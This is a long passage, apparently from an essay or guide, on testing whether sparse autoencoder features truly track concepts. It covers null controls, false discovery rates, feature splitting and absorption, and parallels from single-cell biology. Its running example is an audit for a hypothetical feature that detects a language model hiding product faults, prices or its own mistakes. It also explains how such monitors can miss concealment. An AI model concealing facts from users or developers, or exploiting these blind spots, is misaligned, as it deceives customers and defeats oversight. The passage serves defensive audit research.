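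The noise control suggests an explanation. In a random model, the word "heater" still starts from the same embedding every time, and random layers preserve much of that consistency. A dictionary entry can therefore respond to "heater" alone, and "the word heater" describes it accurately and is easy to test. Heap and colleagues found that features in random models tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth, while features in trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers.

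Defenders of SAEs used the same point in an online thread about this and other critical papers. One commenter argued that single-token features are the easiest to describe, which would explain why the scores are similar. The thread also quotes a 2023 Anthropic control experiment on a one-layer random model, in which researchers found many single-token features but could make little sense of the others. Leo Gao, who has worked on training large SAEs, blamed the evaluation methods and expected features from random models to be much worse on closer inspection.

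These replies are a good defence of SAEs, and Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained models. But the replies don't defend the score well. If an auditor's only evidence for a concealment feature is that a second model can predict its activity from its description, a random model might supply equally good evidence for a feature that detects the word "secret". The auditor can check this by searching a random model's dictionary for concealment with the same labelled replies. If the best entry there does nearly as well as the original feature, a feature can probably pass the test by responding only to the words in the replies.

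### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model and restricted what the dictionary could learn. In their synthetic experiment, the dictionaries rebuilt the activations fairly well but missed most of the true features. Making every feature equally frequent helped TopK but not BatchTopK, a variant that chooses the strongest entries across a batch of activations. With equal frequencies, BatchTopK explained about 67% of the variance but closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 true features.

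Real activations have no answer key, so for these they built three baselines, each with some of the SAE held at or near random values:

- The frozen decoder keeps the dictionary's directions at their random starting values and trains the encoder, which decides when each entry is active.
- The soft-frozen decoder lets each direction move, but only while its cosine similarity to its starting direction stays at 0.8 or above. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.
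- The frozen encoder fixes the random measurements that determine when an entry is active, and trains only the thresholds and the decoder.

The interpretability test had one language model describe 200 random features and another predict from each description which of 100 passages would activate the feature. Half of the passages did, so guessing would score 0.5. Fully trained SAEs averaged 0.90 and the best baseline 0.87. Single-token features are a harder explanation to apply to this result, since some descriptions were abstract, such as words for kindness and people's positive traits.

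Two other tests used the entries to classify texts and to change the model's answers. Sparse probing picks the entry that best separates texts with a concept from texts without it, then measures how well a classifier performs with that entry alone. Causal editing copies selected entries from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language. The table gives the results for BatchTopK at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 160 entries active on average.

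| Dictionary | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The headline comparisons, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing, use whichever baseline did best on each test. No single baseline matched the trained SAEs on everything. Across two models, several layers and three training runs per setting, trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Korznikov and colleagues say the baselines "match" trained SAEs, which is too strong for many of these results, although the gaps are often small. Weaknesses in the tests may also explain some of the closeness. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*,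 Chanin audited the benchmark suite that supplied several of the tests and found problems with noise and with distinguishing one SAE from another.

The baselines are also less random than they sound. With a frozen decoder, the encoder can still learn to respond to real concepts. With a soft-frozen decoder, the directions can also learn a great deal. If $u$ is an entry's random starting direction and $v$ is a meaningful direction perpendicular to it, the entry can move to $0.8u + 0.6v$. Its similarity to $u$ is then 0.8, and its similarity to $v$ is 0.6, which is very high in a space of 2,304 dimensions. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a soft-frozen entry has almost no chance of being able to reach an arbitrary meaningful direction exactly, but an entry may not need to do so to score well on these tests. The frozen encoder is the stricter null for a claim about when a feature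 is active, and about 30% of its entries still scored above 0.7 for interpretability.

These results are much less informative about any one feature, such as the concealment candidate, than about the tests. They are averages over many features, so they don't show that any particular feature is meaningless, but they do show that a good score on a standard test doesn't establish that the SAE found a direction the model uses. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs. They recommend training all three baselines on the same data as the new dictionary, with several random starts where possible, and comparing the dictionary with them on each test separately.

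### Random directions and shuffled data

An auditor can also compare a candidate with random directions in the real model's activations. This takes little work because it needs no new dictionary, but the obvious version can accept far too many candidates. Neeraj and Sarkar (2026), in *What does the Particle Transformer know about QCD?*, studied a neural network that sorts sprays of particles from simulated collisions into ten classes. They removed one feature at a time, measured how much the output changed, and compared the change with the effect of 19 random directions at the same strength. The test should have accepted about 5% of ordinary features by chance, but it accepted 9–63%.

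The likely reason is that the network uses only a small part of its activation space. Just before the output, 17 dimensions out of 128 held 99.99% of the variance. Most random directions largely miss the part that matters, so almost any real feature has a bigger effect. Neeraj and Sarkar therefore drew random directions that follow the shape of the activations. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the coordinates vary and how they vary together, and $g$ is a list of independent draws from a bell curve, the new direction is

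$$v \propto \Sigma^{1/2} g$$

They still accepted up to 9.5% of control features with this null, so they added a second. They shuffled each activation coordinate separately across tokens, which preserves each coordinate's values but destroys the relations between coordinates, and trained SAEs on the result. Requiring features to beat both nulls reduced the acceptance rate for control features to between 0.1% and 1.1%.

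Some claims need a more closely matched comparison. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compared single-token features with other features that were as similar as possible to the token's embedding. Removing the comparison features also had some effect, so part of the original effect came from geometry, but removing the single-token features had a larger effect in all but one setting. A null can also be too easy to reject. In one set of tests in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient*, the null features had almost no association with any token, so rejecting them showed very little.

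To test the search itself, the auditor keeps the same model, dictionary and replies, but randomly shuffles the labels that mark which replies count as concealing. The auditor then searches the whole dictionary again and records the best score. Repeating this 999 times shows how high the best score tends to be by luck alone. The auditor should shuffle the labels of all replies from one scenario as a group, because those replies aren't independent.

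| Null | What it removes | What it means if the null passes |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The link between replies and concealment | The search can produce the result by luck |
| Random model | Everything the model learned | The text and architecture may be enough |
| Partly frozen dictionary | Some of what the SAE could learn | The score doesn't show that the SAE found the right directions |
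| Random directions shaped like the activations | The choice of a particular direction | Many directions would do about as well |
| Shuffled activations | Relations between coordinates | The values of separate coordinates may be enough |

### Searching thousands of features at once

If an auditor tests 16,384 features at a 1% false-positive rate and none of them is related to concealment, about 164 will still pass. If 200 pass in a real search, most of them could easily be false positives.

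One remedy is to divide the error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of even one false hit below 5%, each feature would need a p-value below about 0.000003. This threshold can miss real features with moderate effects. A less strict option is to control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false findings among everything the test accepts. A rate of 10% allows about 10 false features in a list of 100.

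The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is the usual way to control it. The auditor sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$th p-value satisfies

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}q$$

where $q$ is the chosen rate, then accepts the first $k$ features. With 16,384 features and a rate of 10%, accepting 20 features requires the twentieth p-value to be no higher than about 0.00012. Chance alone would put about two features below that level, which is 10% of the 20.

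The procedure also affects how many null draws the auditor needs. With 499 draws, the smallest possible p-value is 1 in 500, or 0.002. If there are 10,000 features and $q$ is 5%, the procedure accepts nothing unless at least 400 features reach that minimum. With 4,999 draws, 40 features are enough. Neeraj and Sarkar increased their draws from 499 to 4,999 at one layer for this reason. Their original test had accepted 58 candidates, most of them with plausible physical meanings such as jet mass. With the better nulls and false discovery control, none passed.

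As a group, the features still partly captured something the network had learned. Before the adjustment for multiple comparisons, 7.5% of the trained network's features at that layer passed the corrected removal test, compared with less than 0.4% in either control. But the evidence wasn't strong enough to certify any one feature, and an auditor who wants to rely on a single feature needs evidence that strong.

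Benjamini–Hochberg needs valid p-values, and *PLSKO*, a paper on gene and protein data, points out that these are hard to calculate for complex data. The knockoff method avoids p-values by giving every feature an artificial copy. The copy has the same correlations with the other features as the original, but carries no additional information about the label. A feature counts as a discovery only if it is clearly more useful than its copy.

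Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied this to a dictionary for Pythia-70M, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews with positive or negative labels. He selected the 512 most active of 32,768 features, made a copy of each, and trained one classifier on all 1,024. For feature $j$, $W_j$ is the size of the classifier's weight on the original minus the size of its weight on the copy. If neither is useful, $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive. The method picks the smallest threshold $t$ that satisfies

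$$\frac{1 + \#\{j: W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j: W_j \ge t\}} \le q$$

The symbol # means "the number of". At a target rate of 10%, 129 features passed. The formula implies that at most 11 copies beat their originals by the same margin, since (1 + 11)/129 is about 9%.

The guarantee depends on the copies being realistic. Enkhbayar generated them as if the features followed a joint bell curve, but SAE features are never negative and are often exactly zero. If a classifier can exploit that difference, the comparison is biased for or against the real features, and the true error rate may not be 10%. Selecting the 512 most active features also excludes most rare ones, and a concealment feature might well be rare. Enkhbayar interprets the other 383 features as noise or spurious correlation, which goes too far, because a useful feature can fail the test when another carries the same information. The reported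 accuracy of 77.4% was measured on the sentences used to train the classifier, so it is weak evidence of accuracy on new ones.

Even a valid false discovery rate of 10% applies to the whole list, averaged over repetitions of the study. It doesn't mean each feature has a 90% chance of being real, and the guarantee no longer holds if the auditor selects only a few features from the list. For an audit with one candidate, testing on new text is simpler. If the auditor tests only that candidate on the new text, they make only one comparison there, however many entries they searched in the naming text. Testing 50 meaningless candidates at a 1% error rate would give about a 40% chance that at least one passes, if the tests are independent.

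### How many nulls to run, and when to stop

Neither field has an agreed standard for this, so the numbers below are a proposal based on the results and calculations above. The auditor runs the nulls on a part of the naming text that the search didn't use, before opening the test text.

1. Fix the search, the labelling instructions, the score and the threshold. Check that the test accepts at least one feature whose meaning is already well established, because a test that rejects everything would also reject all the nulls.
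2. Shuffle the concealment labels 999 times, repeating the full search each time. Stop if ten or more shuffles produce a best entry that equals or beats the real candidate, since the p-value is then above 1%.
3. Collect 100 null candidates of each of three kinds: entries from a random model's dictionary, entries from a frozen-encoder dictionary, and random directions shaped like the activations. Use the ones that the search ranks highest, and match them to the candidate on how often they are active.
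4. Mix the nulls with the real candidate, so that the person or model writing and scoring the labels can't tell which is which.
5. Stop if the test accepts ten or more of the 100 nulls of any kind.

The limit of ten is meant for an auditor who wants a test that accepts no more than 5% of null candidates. If the true acceptance rate is 5%, ten or more out of 100 nulls will pass about 3% of the time. If it is 20%, fewer than ten will pass about 0.2% of the time. Twenty nulls would be too few, because a test that accepts 10% of nulls has a 12% chance of rejecting all 20. These figures hold only if the nulls are independent. Entries from one dictionary often overlap, so an auditor who finds many near-duplicates should collect more nulls.

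If meaningless candidates pass the test, the test is faulty, and the auditor has to repair it and run a fresh set of meaningless candidates before returning to the real one. For instance, if random-model entries pass, the concealing replies may just differ in wording from the honest ones, in which case the auditor needs better-matched scenarios.

The random-model and frozen-encoder nulls take the most compute because each requires training a new dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one graphics processor to train each of theirs, and a dictionary for a frontier model would take far more. An auditor without that much compute can still run the shuffled-label and random-direction nulls, which need no training, but should then say in the audit that nobody has checked whether a random model would pass.

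## Deciding whether the candidate is one feature, a fragment or a mixture

A candidate can beat every null, such as shuffled labels or random directions, and still have the wrong boundaries, because those comparisons only test whether it tracks something real. A candidate labeled "concealment" is a fragment of a broader concept if it is active only when the model hides a product fault. It is a mixture if it is also active whenever the model reassures a worried customer, honestly or not. Biologists run into both errors when they choose how finely to cluster cells.

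### How a setting creates cell types

A common way to cluster cells is to connect each one to its nearest neighbours, the cells with the most similar gene activity, and then look for groups with many internal connections. *Chapter 5 Clustering*, from a guide by the open-source biological software project Bioconductor, runs such a method on 4,080 blood cells and gets 23 clusters with 5 neighbours per cell, 19 with 10, and 9 with 50. Small variations and noise are more likely to produce extra clusters where many cells lie close together, so a common cell type can look more diverse than it is.

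Sant, Mucke and Corces (2025), in *CHOIR improves significance-based detection of cell types and states from single-cell data*, point out that analysts often try several settings and keep the result that fits their intuition. An expected cell type can therefore appear because the analyst adjusted the settings to produce it.

Grabski, Street and Irizarry (2023), in *Significance analysis for clustering with single-cell RNA-sequencing data*, built a statistical test into the clustering. The algorithm arranges the cells in a tree, with all of them at the root and a division in two at each fork. An earlier version of the test, available in the software package *sigclust2*, treats a single cluster as a bell curve in many dimensions. Grabski and colleagues adapted it to gene counts. *Significance Analysis for Clustering Single-Cell RNA-Sequencing Data* (2023), a blog post that works through their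 code, shows the steps at each fork:

1. Measure how far apart the two branches are.
2. Simulate artificial cells from a single population, with the same average gene activity and correlations as the real cells.
3. Divide the artificial cells in two with the same clustering algorithm, and measure the separation again. Repeat this ten times.
4. Keep the real split only if its separation is far above the artificial ones. Otherwise, treat all the cells at that fork as one cluster.

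The measure of separation is

$$Q = \frac{E_{\text{all}} - E_1 - E_2}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of cells and each $E$ adds up the squared distances between the cells in a group and the group's average. $Q$ is large when the cells are much closer to their own branch's average than to the overall one.

In the earlier example of one gene in 200 cells, suppose the cells follow a single bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Splitting them at the middle gives a $Q$ of about 0.64. The artificial cells give about the same, so the split fails. If there are two real types, with averages of −3 and 3, $Q$ is about 9. A single population with the same overall spread gives about 6.4 and rarely more than 8, so the split passes. As in ClusterDE, the artificial cells have to go through the same clustering as the real ones. If the analyst divided them at random instead, their $Q$ would be close to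 zero, and the meaningless split in the first case would look real by comparison.

In the blog post's demonstration, 1,154 cells came from two known groups of equal size. The real separation was about 3,542, while the artificial ones ranged from 848 to 1,140. The program kept that split and made no others.

Grabski and colleagues then applied their method to two large reference collections, the Human Lung Cell Atlas and an atlas of the mouse cerebellar cortex. They found several cases of over-clustering, which are divisions with too little statistical support. The method also reproduced cell type definitions that experiments had confirmed, so it wasn't just merging everything. Errors in an atlas can spread because researchers use the cell types in existing datasets to label new datasets. A split that fails the test may still be real, because the data may have too few cells to detect a small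 difference.

### The opposite error

A method that avoids false splits may do so by merging real types. Sant and colleagues compared their own method, CHOIR, with 14 others on 100 simulated datasets. In the 25 datasets with only one population, three methods consistently avoided splitting it: CHOIR, SC3 and the method from Grabski and colleagues. But SC3 and the Grabski method sometimes merged distinct groups in more complex simulations. Sant and colleagues attribute this partly to testing from the root of the tree downwards. Near the root, each branch contains many different kinds of cell, which can hide the difference between the branches. If the test finds no difference there, the algorithm never examines the smaller groups below.

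CHOIR first divides the cells until the clusters are clearly too fine, then considers merging them, starting with the most similar pairs. For each pair, it trains some classifiers to tell the two clusters apart and others on shuffled cluster labels. If the real labels are no easier to learn than the shuffled ones, it merges the clusters. This comparison seems too likely to keep clusters separate, because the algorithm formed them to be different, while the shuffled labels are random. CHOIR's results on the single-population datasets suggest that the full procedure is stricter, but an auditor who borrows only the comparison would lose that protection.

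Sant and colleagues also tested CHOIR on data with better evidence about what the groups should be. One dataset mixed cells from 190 cancer cell lines, and cells from different lines should never share a cluster. Of the six methods tested on it, only CHOIR separated all 190 lines. Another dataset contained measurements of RNA and 228 surface proteins from 159,827 blood cells. The researchers clustered the cells by RNA alone, then checked whether neighbouring clusters differed in their proteins. The Grabski method found fewer clusters than CHOIR, yet some of its neighbouring clusters had no detectable protein differences, so it probably merged some distinct groups and split others. CHOIR's developers ran these comparisons themselves, but neither the cell lines nor the proteins depend on how CHOIR defines a cluster.

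Rare cell types make the trade-off harder. CHOIR can typically detect clusters as small as 20–30 cells. But *Rarity*, a paper on finding rare cells in imaging data, warns that a sequencing dataset covers tens of thousands of genes, and any small group of similar cells that differs in just one gene could count as a rare type. A method that accepts all such groups may produce many false types.

### Splitting, absorption and hedging

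Dictionary size has a similar effect to clustering resolution. In feature splitting, one entry in a small dictionary corresponds to several narrower entries in a larger one. In early research at Anthropic, an entry for base64 (a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters) split in a larger dictionary into separate entries for letters, digits and encoded text. A concealment entry might likewise split into entries for concealing product faults, prices and the model's own mistakes.

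A larger dictionary can also combine concepts. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can represent all nine coloured shapes with six entries, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger one can have a separate entry for each combination, so that only one is active for a blue square. Because training penalizes having many entries active at once, it can favour the nine combinations even though the model has only six concepts.

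Korznikov and colleagues also list absorption and hedging among the known failures of SAEs. In absorption, a general entry is inactive in some of the cases it should cover because a narrower entry represents them instead. Suppose that concealment has the direction $g$, and that concealing a product recall adds a second direction $r$, which never occurs without $g$. The two directions are perpendicular and have length 1, so a reply that conceals a recall has the activation $g + r$. A dictionary with one entry for each direction uses both at strength 1, for a penalty of $2\lambda$. A dictionary with one entry for $g$ and another for the combined direction $(g + r)/\sqrt{2}$ can rebuild the activation from the combined entry alone, at strength $\sqrt{2}$, for a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activation perfectly, so training favours the second, which has the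 lower penalty.

The encoder can do this by computing $g - r$ for the general entry, which gives 1 for ordinary concealment and $1 - 1 = 0$ for a concealed recall. The passages that activate the entry most would all show concealment, so "concealment" would be a reasonable label. But the entry would be inactive when the sales assistant leaves out the heater recall.

Hedging happens when a dictionary is too small to give correlated concepts separate entries, so one entry partly represents both. Suppose a single entry has to cover concealment and reassurance, whose directions are perpendicular. In the training text, half of the concealing replies are also reassuring, and reassurance never occurs without concealment. If we write concealment as the first coordinate and reassurance as the second, the activations are $(1, 0)$ half the time and $(1, 1)$ the other half. An entry that points straight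 at concealment has an average squared error of 0.5. The best single direction is about $(0.85, 0.53)$, which reduces the error to 0.19. If the auditor later tests an honest reply that reassures the customer, the entry will activate at strength 0.53.

A larger dictionary can fix hedging but creates more opportunities for absorption, so an auditor can't avoid both problems just by choosing a very large or very small one.

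### Comparing dictionaries of different sizes

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs find a set of features that is unique, complete and indivisible. They used eight dictionaries for GPT-2 Small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 entries, and two for Gemma-2-2B.

Leask and colleagues' first method, stitching, adds an entry from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measures the reconstruction error. If the error falls, the entry carries information the smaller dictionary lacked. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary probably already represented the same thing, and the combined version now counts it twice. For GPT-2, additions tended to reduce the error when their cosine similarity to every existing entry was below 0.7, so they used that as the cutoff. For Gemma they chose 0.4.

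Of the 1,536 entries in the second-smallest GPT-2 dictionary, 657 had no close match in the smallest. One of them was for the phrase "make sure". The smallest dictionary's error was about 22% higher where that entry was active than elsewhere, compared with 13% higher for the dictionary that contained it. Smaller dictionaries can therefore leave out some information, as well as group other information more broadly.

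The second method trains another SAE on the dictionary's directions. Leask and colleagues used one with 2,304 entries to break down the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 entries. An entry for Albert Einstein broke down into parts that included ones for scientists, famous people, German, and words starting with a capital E. In a test with 1,000 entries, a language model used descriptions of an entry's parts to pick the matching entry from five options. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

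These results show that dictionaries of different sizes divide the same activations differently. They are weaker evidence that the smaller parts are the real units. The parts accounted for only about 55% of the variance in the directions, and the model may still use "Einstein" as a single concept even if its direction overlaps with the one for scientists. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing one to suit the task, but they have no way to identify the best size in advance.

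### Concepts that curve

Some concepts may not have a single direction at any dictionary size. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied concepts with a range of related values, such as temperatures, years and days of the week. In Llama-3.1-8B, the activations for each concept lie along a curved region, and the days form a loop. Moving activations along such a region, for example from Wednesday to Thursday, changed the model's output probabilities smoothly, which suggests that the model uses the region's shape.

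The SAEs that Bhalla and colleagues trained, using five different designs, spread each concept over many partly redundant entries, although a small group of entries could in principle represent the whole region. For days, entries tended to specialize in particular days. For years, some entries were active once every ten years, depending on the last digit, while others carried information about the decade. Anyone who studied one of these entries alone could easily give it a misleading label.

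A model might represent candour along a curve from full disclosure, through vagueness, to leaving out a fact entirely, though nobody has shown this. An entry that covers the middle of the curve would be active for vague replies and inactive for the most serious omissions. An auditor who assumes that stronger concealment always produces stronger activity would mistake those omissions for honest replies.

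To find entries that belong together, Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures. Two of them worked best, and both use information about which entries are active together. One is the Ising model, borrowed from physics. If $s_i$ is 1 when entry $i$ is active and −1 when it isn't, the logarithm of the probability of a pattern of activity is

$$\log p(s) = C + \sum_i h_i s_i + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}s_i s_j$$

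The constant $C$ makes the probabilities add up to 1, and the $h_i$ terms account for how often each entry is active. $J_{ij}$ is positive if entries $i$ and $j$ tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other, after accounting for the other entries. Strongly negative values can reveal fragments of one concept. For example, entries for Monday and Tuesday are rarely active at the same position, but both belong to the days of the week.

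Cosine similarity between the directions did not recover the groups, so the matching rule in stitching may miss other fragments of the same concept, even though it can find near-copies of a candidate. The comparison of measures covered only three concepts, with three entries for each, and Bhalla and colleagues describe such grouping as an unreliable workaround. An auditor should therefore use both kinds of evidence and check the proposed groups by reading examples.

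### Tracing the candidate's relatives

The following proposed procedure adapts these methods to an audit. It uses only the naming text, so the test text stays sealed.

1. **Train dictionaries at several sizes.** For example, the auditor could use 16,384, 32,768, 65,536 and 131,072 entries, with the same activations and the same number of active entries. Some differences will come from the random starting values, so at least one size needs a second training run for comparison.
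2. **Trace parents and children.** An entry in a larger dictionary is probably a child of one in a smaller dictionary if their directions are similar and the child is active almost only where the parent is. The auditor also adds entries that tend to be active together with the candidate, or that exclude it while appearing in related texts.
3. **Test the splits.** The auditor checks whether the children differ more than two halves of a single population would, and whether they differ in anything besides their activations.
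4. **Merge the children.** The auditor treats them as one feature and checks whether the audit loses a distinction it needs.
5. **Search for missed cases.** The auditor looks for replies that meet the definition of concealment but don't activate the candidate.

Biologists already trace clusters in much the same way. *Single‐Cell Mapping Identifies Aging‐Associated Neutrophil Remodeling Across Multiple Organs*, a study of a common type of white blood cell, used the program clustree to follow clusters across resolutions from 0.1 to 1.5. Clustree shows what share of each cluster's cells goes into each cluster at the next resolution. The researchers looked for clear parent-child links between clusters without excessive fragmentation, and chose a resolution of 0.8.

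For step 3, the auditor can adapt the test from Grabski and colleagues. The auditor collects the activations where the parent is active and simulates artificial ones from a single bell-shaped population with the same averages and correlations. The same algorithm then divides each set in two, and the auditor compares how well the groups separate. Real activations may not follow a bell curve, so a split could pass the test for that reason alone. A better check, modelled on the protein measurements in blood cells, uses evidence that played no part in training the dictionary. For instance, if the model discloses a hidden price when the user asks a second time but keeps denying its own mistakes, that would support treating the two as different kinds of concealment.

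Whether to merge the child features depends on the audit's question. Suppose the parent is active in 200 of 250 concealing replies. In the largest dictionary, one child is active in 90 replies about product faults, another in 60 about prices and a third in 40 about the model's own mistakes. If the auditor wants to know whether a sales assistant conceals anything from customers, they can merge the three by putting their strengths on a common scale and taking the highest. If the auditor wants to know whether the model hides its mistakes from its developers, merging loses the distinction they need between mistakes and the other topics. The three children also cover at most 190 replies, so at least 10 of the replies that activated the parent need another explanation.

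Step 5 needs examples of many different kinds of concealment, because absorption affects particular kinds. Twenty rewordings of the heater story would test only one. When a reply fails to activate the candidate, the auditor can bypass the encoder and measure the length of the reply's activation along the candidate's direction. In the absorption example, the activation $g + r$ still has a length of 1 along $g$, even though the general entry has a strength of zero. The combined entry would also be active, with a cosine similarity of about 0.71 to the general one. Together, a positive length along the candidate's direction and a similar active entry are good signs of absorption. If neither is present, the auditor may be looking at a different fragment, or the dictionary may not represent that kind of concealment. The direct measurement can't replace the entry, because other concepts with overlapping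 directions also affect it.

### When the auditor wants to show absence

When an auditor wants to report that a model conceals nothing, a feature that is inactive when it should be active is a much more serious problem than one that is active too often. The auditor can find unwarranted activations by reading the harmless replies where they occur, but nothing prompts the auditor to look at the replies the feature missed.

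| Problem | Concealing replies | Honest replies |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment | The feature misses most kinds of concealment | Little effect |
| Absorption | The feature misses particular kinds | Little effect |
| Hedging | Weak concealment may stay below the threshold | The correlated concept activates the feature |
| No entry for the concept | Every entry may miss it | No effect |

Fragments and absorption are the most dangerous errors in the candidate itself. If concealment is split evenly across five entries that never overlap, an auditor who monitors only one of them will miss 80% of cases. That entry could still perform very well on the kind of case it was named after.

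Hedging mostly causes false alarms, but an auditor who raises the threshold to avoid them can miss concealment. In the earlier example, an honest, reassuring reply activates the entry at 0.53. A reply with concealment at half strength and no reassurance reaches only about 0.43. Any threshold high enough to exclude the honest reply would also miss the concealing one.

A missing entry is harder to detect because it has no activity to examine. Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs trained on artificial data recovered mainly the most frequent features. Concealment may be rare in ordinary training text, so a dictionary may have no entry for it. A larger dictionary might include one, as the larger GPT-2 dictionary did for "make sure", but size doesn't guarantee this. If the search for missed cases finds a kind of concealment that no entry detects, the auditor can't use the dictionary to show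 that this kind is absent.

For a claim of absence, the auditor should therefore monitor the whole family of related entries, from more than one dictionary size, and measure how often the family detects known cases. Monitoring more entries increases the risk of false alarms. If five entries each exceed their threshold in 1% of honest replies, up to 5% of those replies will trigger at least one. The auditor can limit this by setting one threshold for the family's combined score instead of one for each entry.

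Over-splitting is less likely to undermine a claim that the model did conceal something, because even an entry that covers only product recalls can lead the auditor to the heater reply.

### Whether there is a right level of division

Bioconductor likens asking for the best clustering without a purpose to asking for the best magnification on a microscope. On this view, questions about the "true" number of clusters are usually meaningless, and each way of dividing the cells is as real as any other. In practice, researchers often choose the resolution to suit their purpose. The neutrophil study used 0.8 to find subtypes of one kind of cell. *Prediction of immunotherapeutic responses by a classifier model*, a study of colorectal cancer, used 0.2 because the aim was to find the major cell types, and higher settings produced small clusters that the researchers couldn't name.

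The microscope comparison is a good argument against looking for one correct resolution, but divisions are not all equally real. Two cancer cell lines differ regardless of what an algorithm returns, but if a division appears just as clearly in cells simulated from a single population, it is not evidence of a real difference. Tests like the one from Grabski and colleagues can rule out some divisions, and we can then choose among the rest based on our purpose.

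Doyle (2022), *Cell types as species*, is useful for thinking about the remaining disagreements. As one species gradually becomes two, the populations may come to differ in appearance, in genes and in their ability to interbreed, but not always in the same order. Biologists agree that there is one species at the start and two at the end, but in between their count depends on which criterion they prefer. Doyle suggests that cell types might have a similar grey zone, where the count depends on whether biologists use shape, location, gene activity or some other criterion. He also quotes a biologist who calls the concept of cell type "poorly defined and incredibly useful".

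Features could easily have the same problem. Concealing a recall and concealing a price might have similar directions but different effects on the model's replies, so one auditor could reasonably count one feature while another counts two. Bhalla and colleagues would object to choosing between these counts, because the basic unit may be a curved region that no single entry represents. For an audit, the most practical approach is to choose the level of detail that matches the conclusion. A broad claim about concealment needs a family of entries that covers every kind in the definition, and a claim about hidden mistakes needs entries that separate them from other omissions.

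The auditor shouldn't use purpose as an excuse to choose whichever level gives the best result. The auditor has to select the dictionary size and the members of the family using the naming text, and record them in the plan before opening the test text. The search is also larger than before, because the four dictionaries in the example have 245,760 entries in total. Each run of the shuffled-label null therefore has to cover all four, including any merging of entries.

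## Ruling out artifacts of the text, the prompt format and the tool

Even a family of entries with sensible boundaries may reflect how the auditor collected the text or trained the dictionary. Suppose every concealing reply comes from a scenario the auditor wrote, and every honest one comes from a real customer chat. A feature that responds to invented scenarios would separate the two groups almost perfectly. It would do better than a baseline with shuffled labels, and just as well on new text from the same two sources. Biologists call it a batch artifact when researchers mistake a difference caused by how or where they collected the data for a real one.

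### How experiments create false cell types

Many sequencing machines capture each cell in its own droplet, and the barcode meant to identify the cell actually identifies the droplet. Damaged cells leak RNA into the surrounding liquid, and some of this "ambient RNA" ends up in droplets with other cells. In *Understanding and mitigating the impact of ambient mRNA contamination*, Arora, James and Charoensawan (2025) examined blood samples in which antibody genes seemed active in many kinds of cell, although only B cells and the plasma cells that develop from them should use those genes.

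Leaked RNA can even produce a false cell type. *Neuronal ambient RNA contamination causes misinterpreted and masked cell types* (2022) found RNA from neurons in single-nucleus data for every type of glia, the brain's supporting cells, unless researchers had physically separated neuronal and glial nuclei before sequencing. Earlier studies had labeled some of these contaminated nuclei as immature oligodendrocytes, a developing form of the cells that insulate nerve fibres.

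Two cells can also enter the same droplet, forming what biologists call a doublet. They share a barcode, so the table records them as one cell with both sets of markers. *APOE and TREM2 regulate amyloid responsive microglia in Alzheimer's disease* describes three groups of supposed microglia, the brain's resident immune cells, that also carried markers of oligodendrocytes, astrocytes or neurons. These groups tended to have more active genes and more RNA than other microglia. The researchers treated them as contaminated, and doublets would explain the extra RNA. Mixed markers alone don't prove that a recorded cell is a doublet, because some single cells express markers of two types.

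Laboratories also differ in their equipment, timing and handling. Lin and Yu mention barcode swapping, in which the sequencing process assigns RNA from one sample to another. The way a laboratory takes tissue apart can also change the cells before anyone measures them.

### Microglia that the experiment activated

Laboratories often separate brain tissue into single cells by digesting it with enzymes at 37 °C. Marsh, Walker and colleagues (2022), in *Dissection of artifactual and confounding glial signatures by single-cell sequencing*, suspected that this changes gene activity in microglia, which are very sensitive to their surroundings. They compared digestion with grinding the tissue on ice, and tried each method with and without drugs that stop cells from making new RNA and proteins. The procedure had probably caused any pattern that appeared only without the drugs.

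They sequenced 19,563 cells from 12 mice, three for each combination. One cluster came almost entirely from tissue digested without the drugs. Its cells had high activity in stress genes and in immune signalling genes such as *Ccl3* and *Ccl4*, so a researcher could easily have taken them for microglia responding to a disease. Standard quality checks would not have removed these cells, because they scored at least as well as the others.

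The drugs might also have altered the cells, so Marsh and colleagues compared cold-ground tissue with and without the drugs and found no significant differences in gene activity. *Ccl3* and *Ccl4* were also active in a second, much smaller group of microglia. The team tagged *Ccl4* RNA in tissue they had frozen immediately and found a few such cells there too, so the two genes marked a real state in this group even though they marked an artifact in the first.

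They also found the same pattern in several published datasets from other laboratories, which had used different enzymes and sequencing methods. Two cell atlases had labeled the affected cells as extra kinds of microglia. In two studies that compared conditions, the pattern was stronger in one condition than in the other, so it could be mistaken for an effect of the condition. In one of their own experiments, one sample developed the pattern after spending longer at room temperature and the other three did not, a difference they could not have seen with only one sample.

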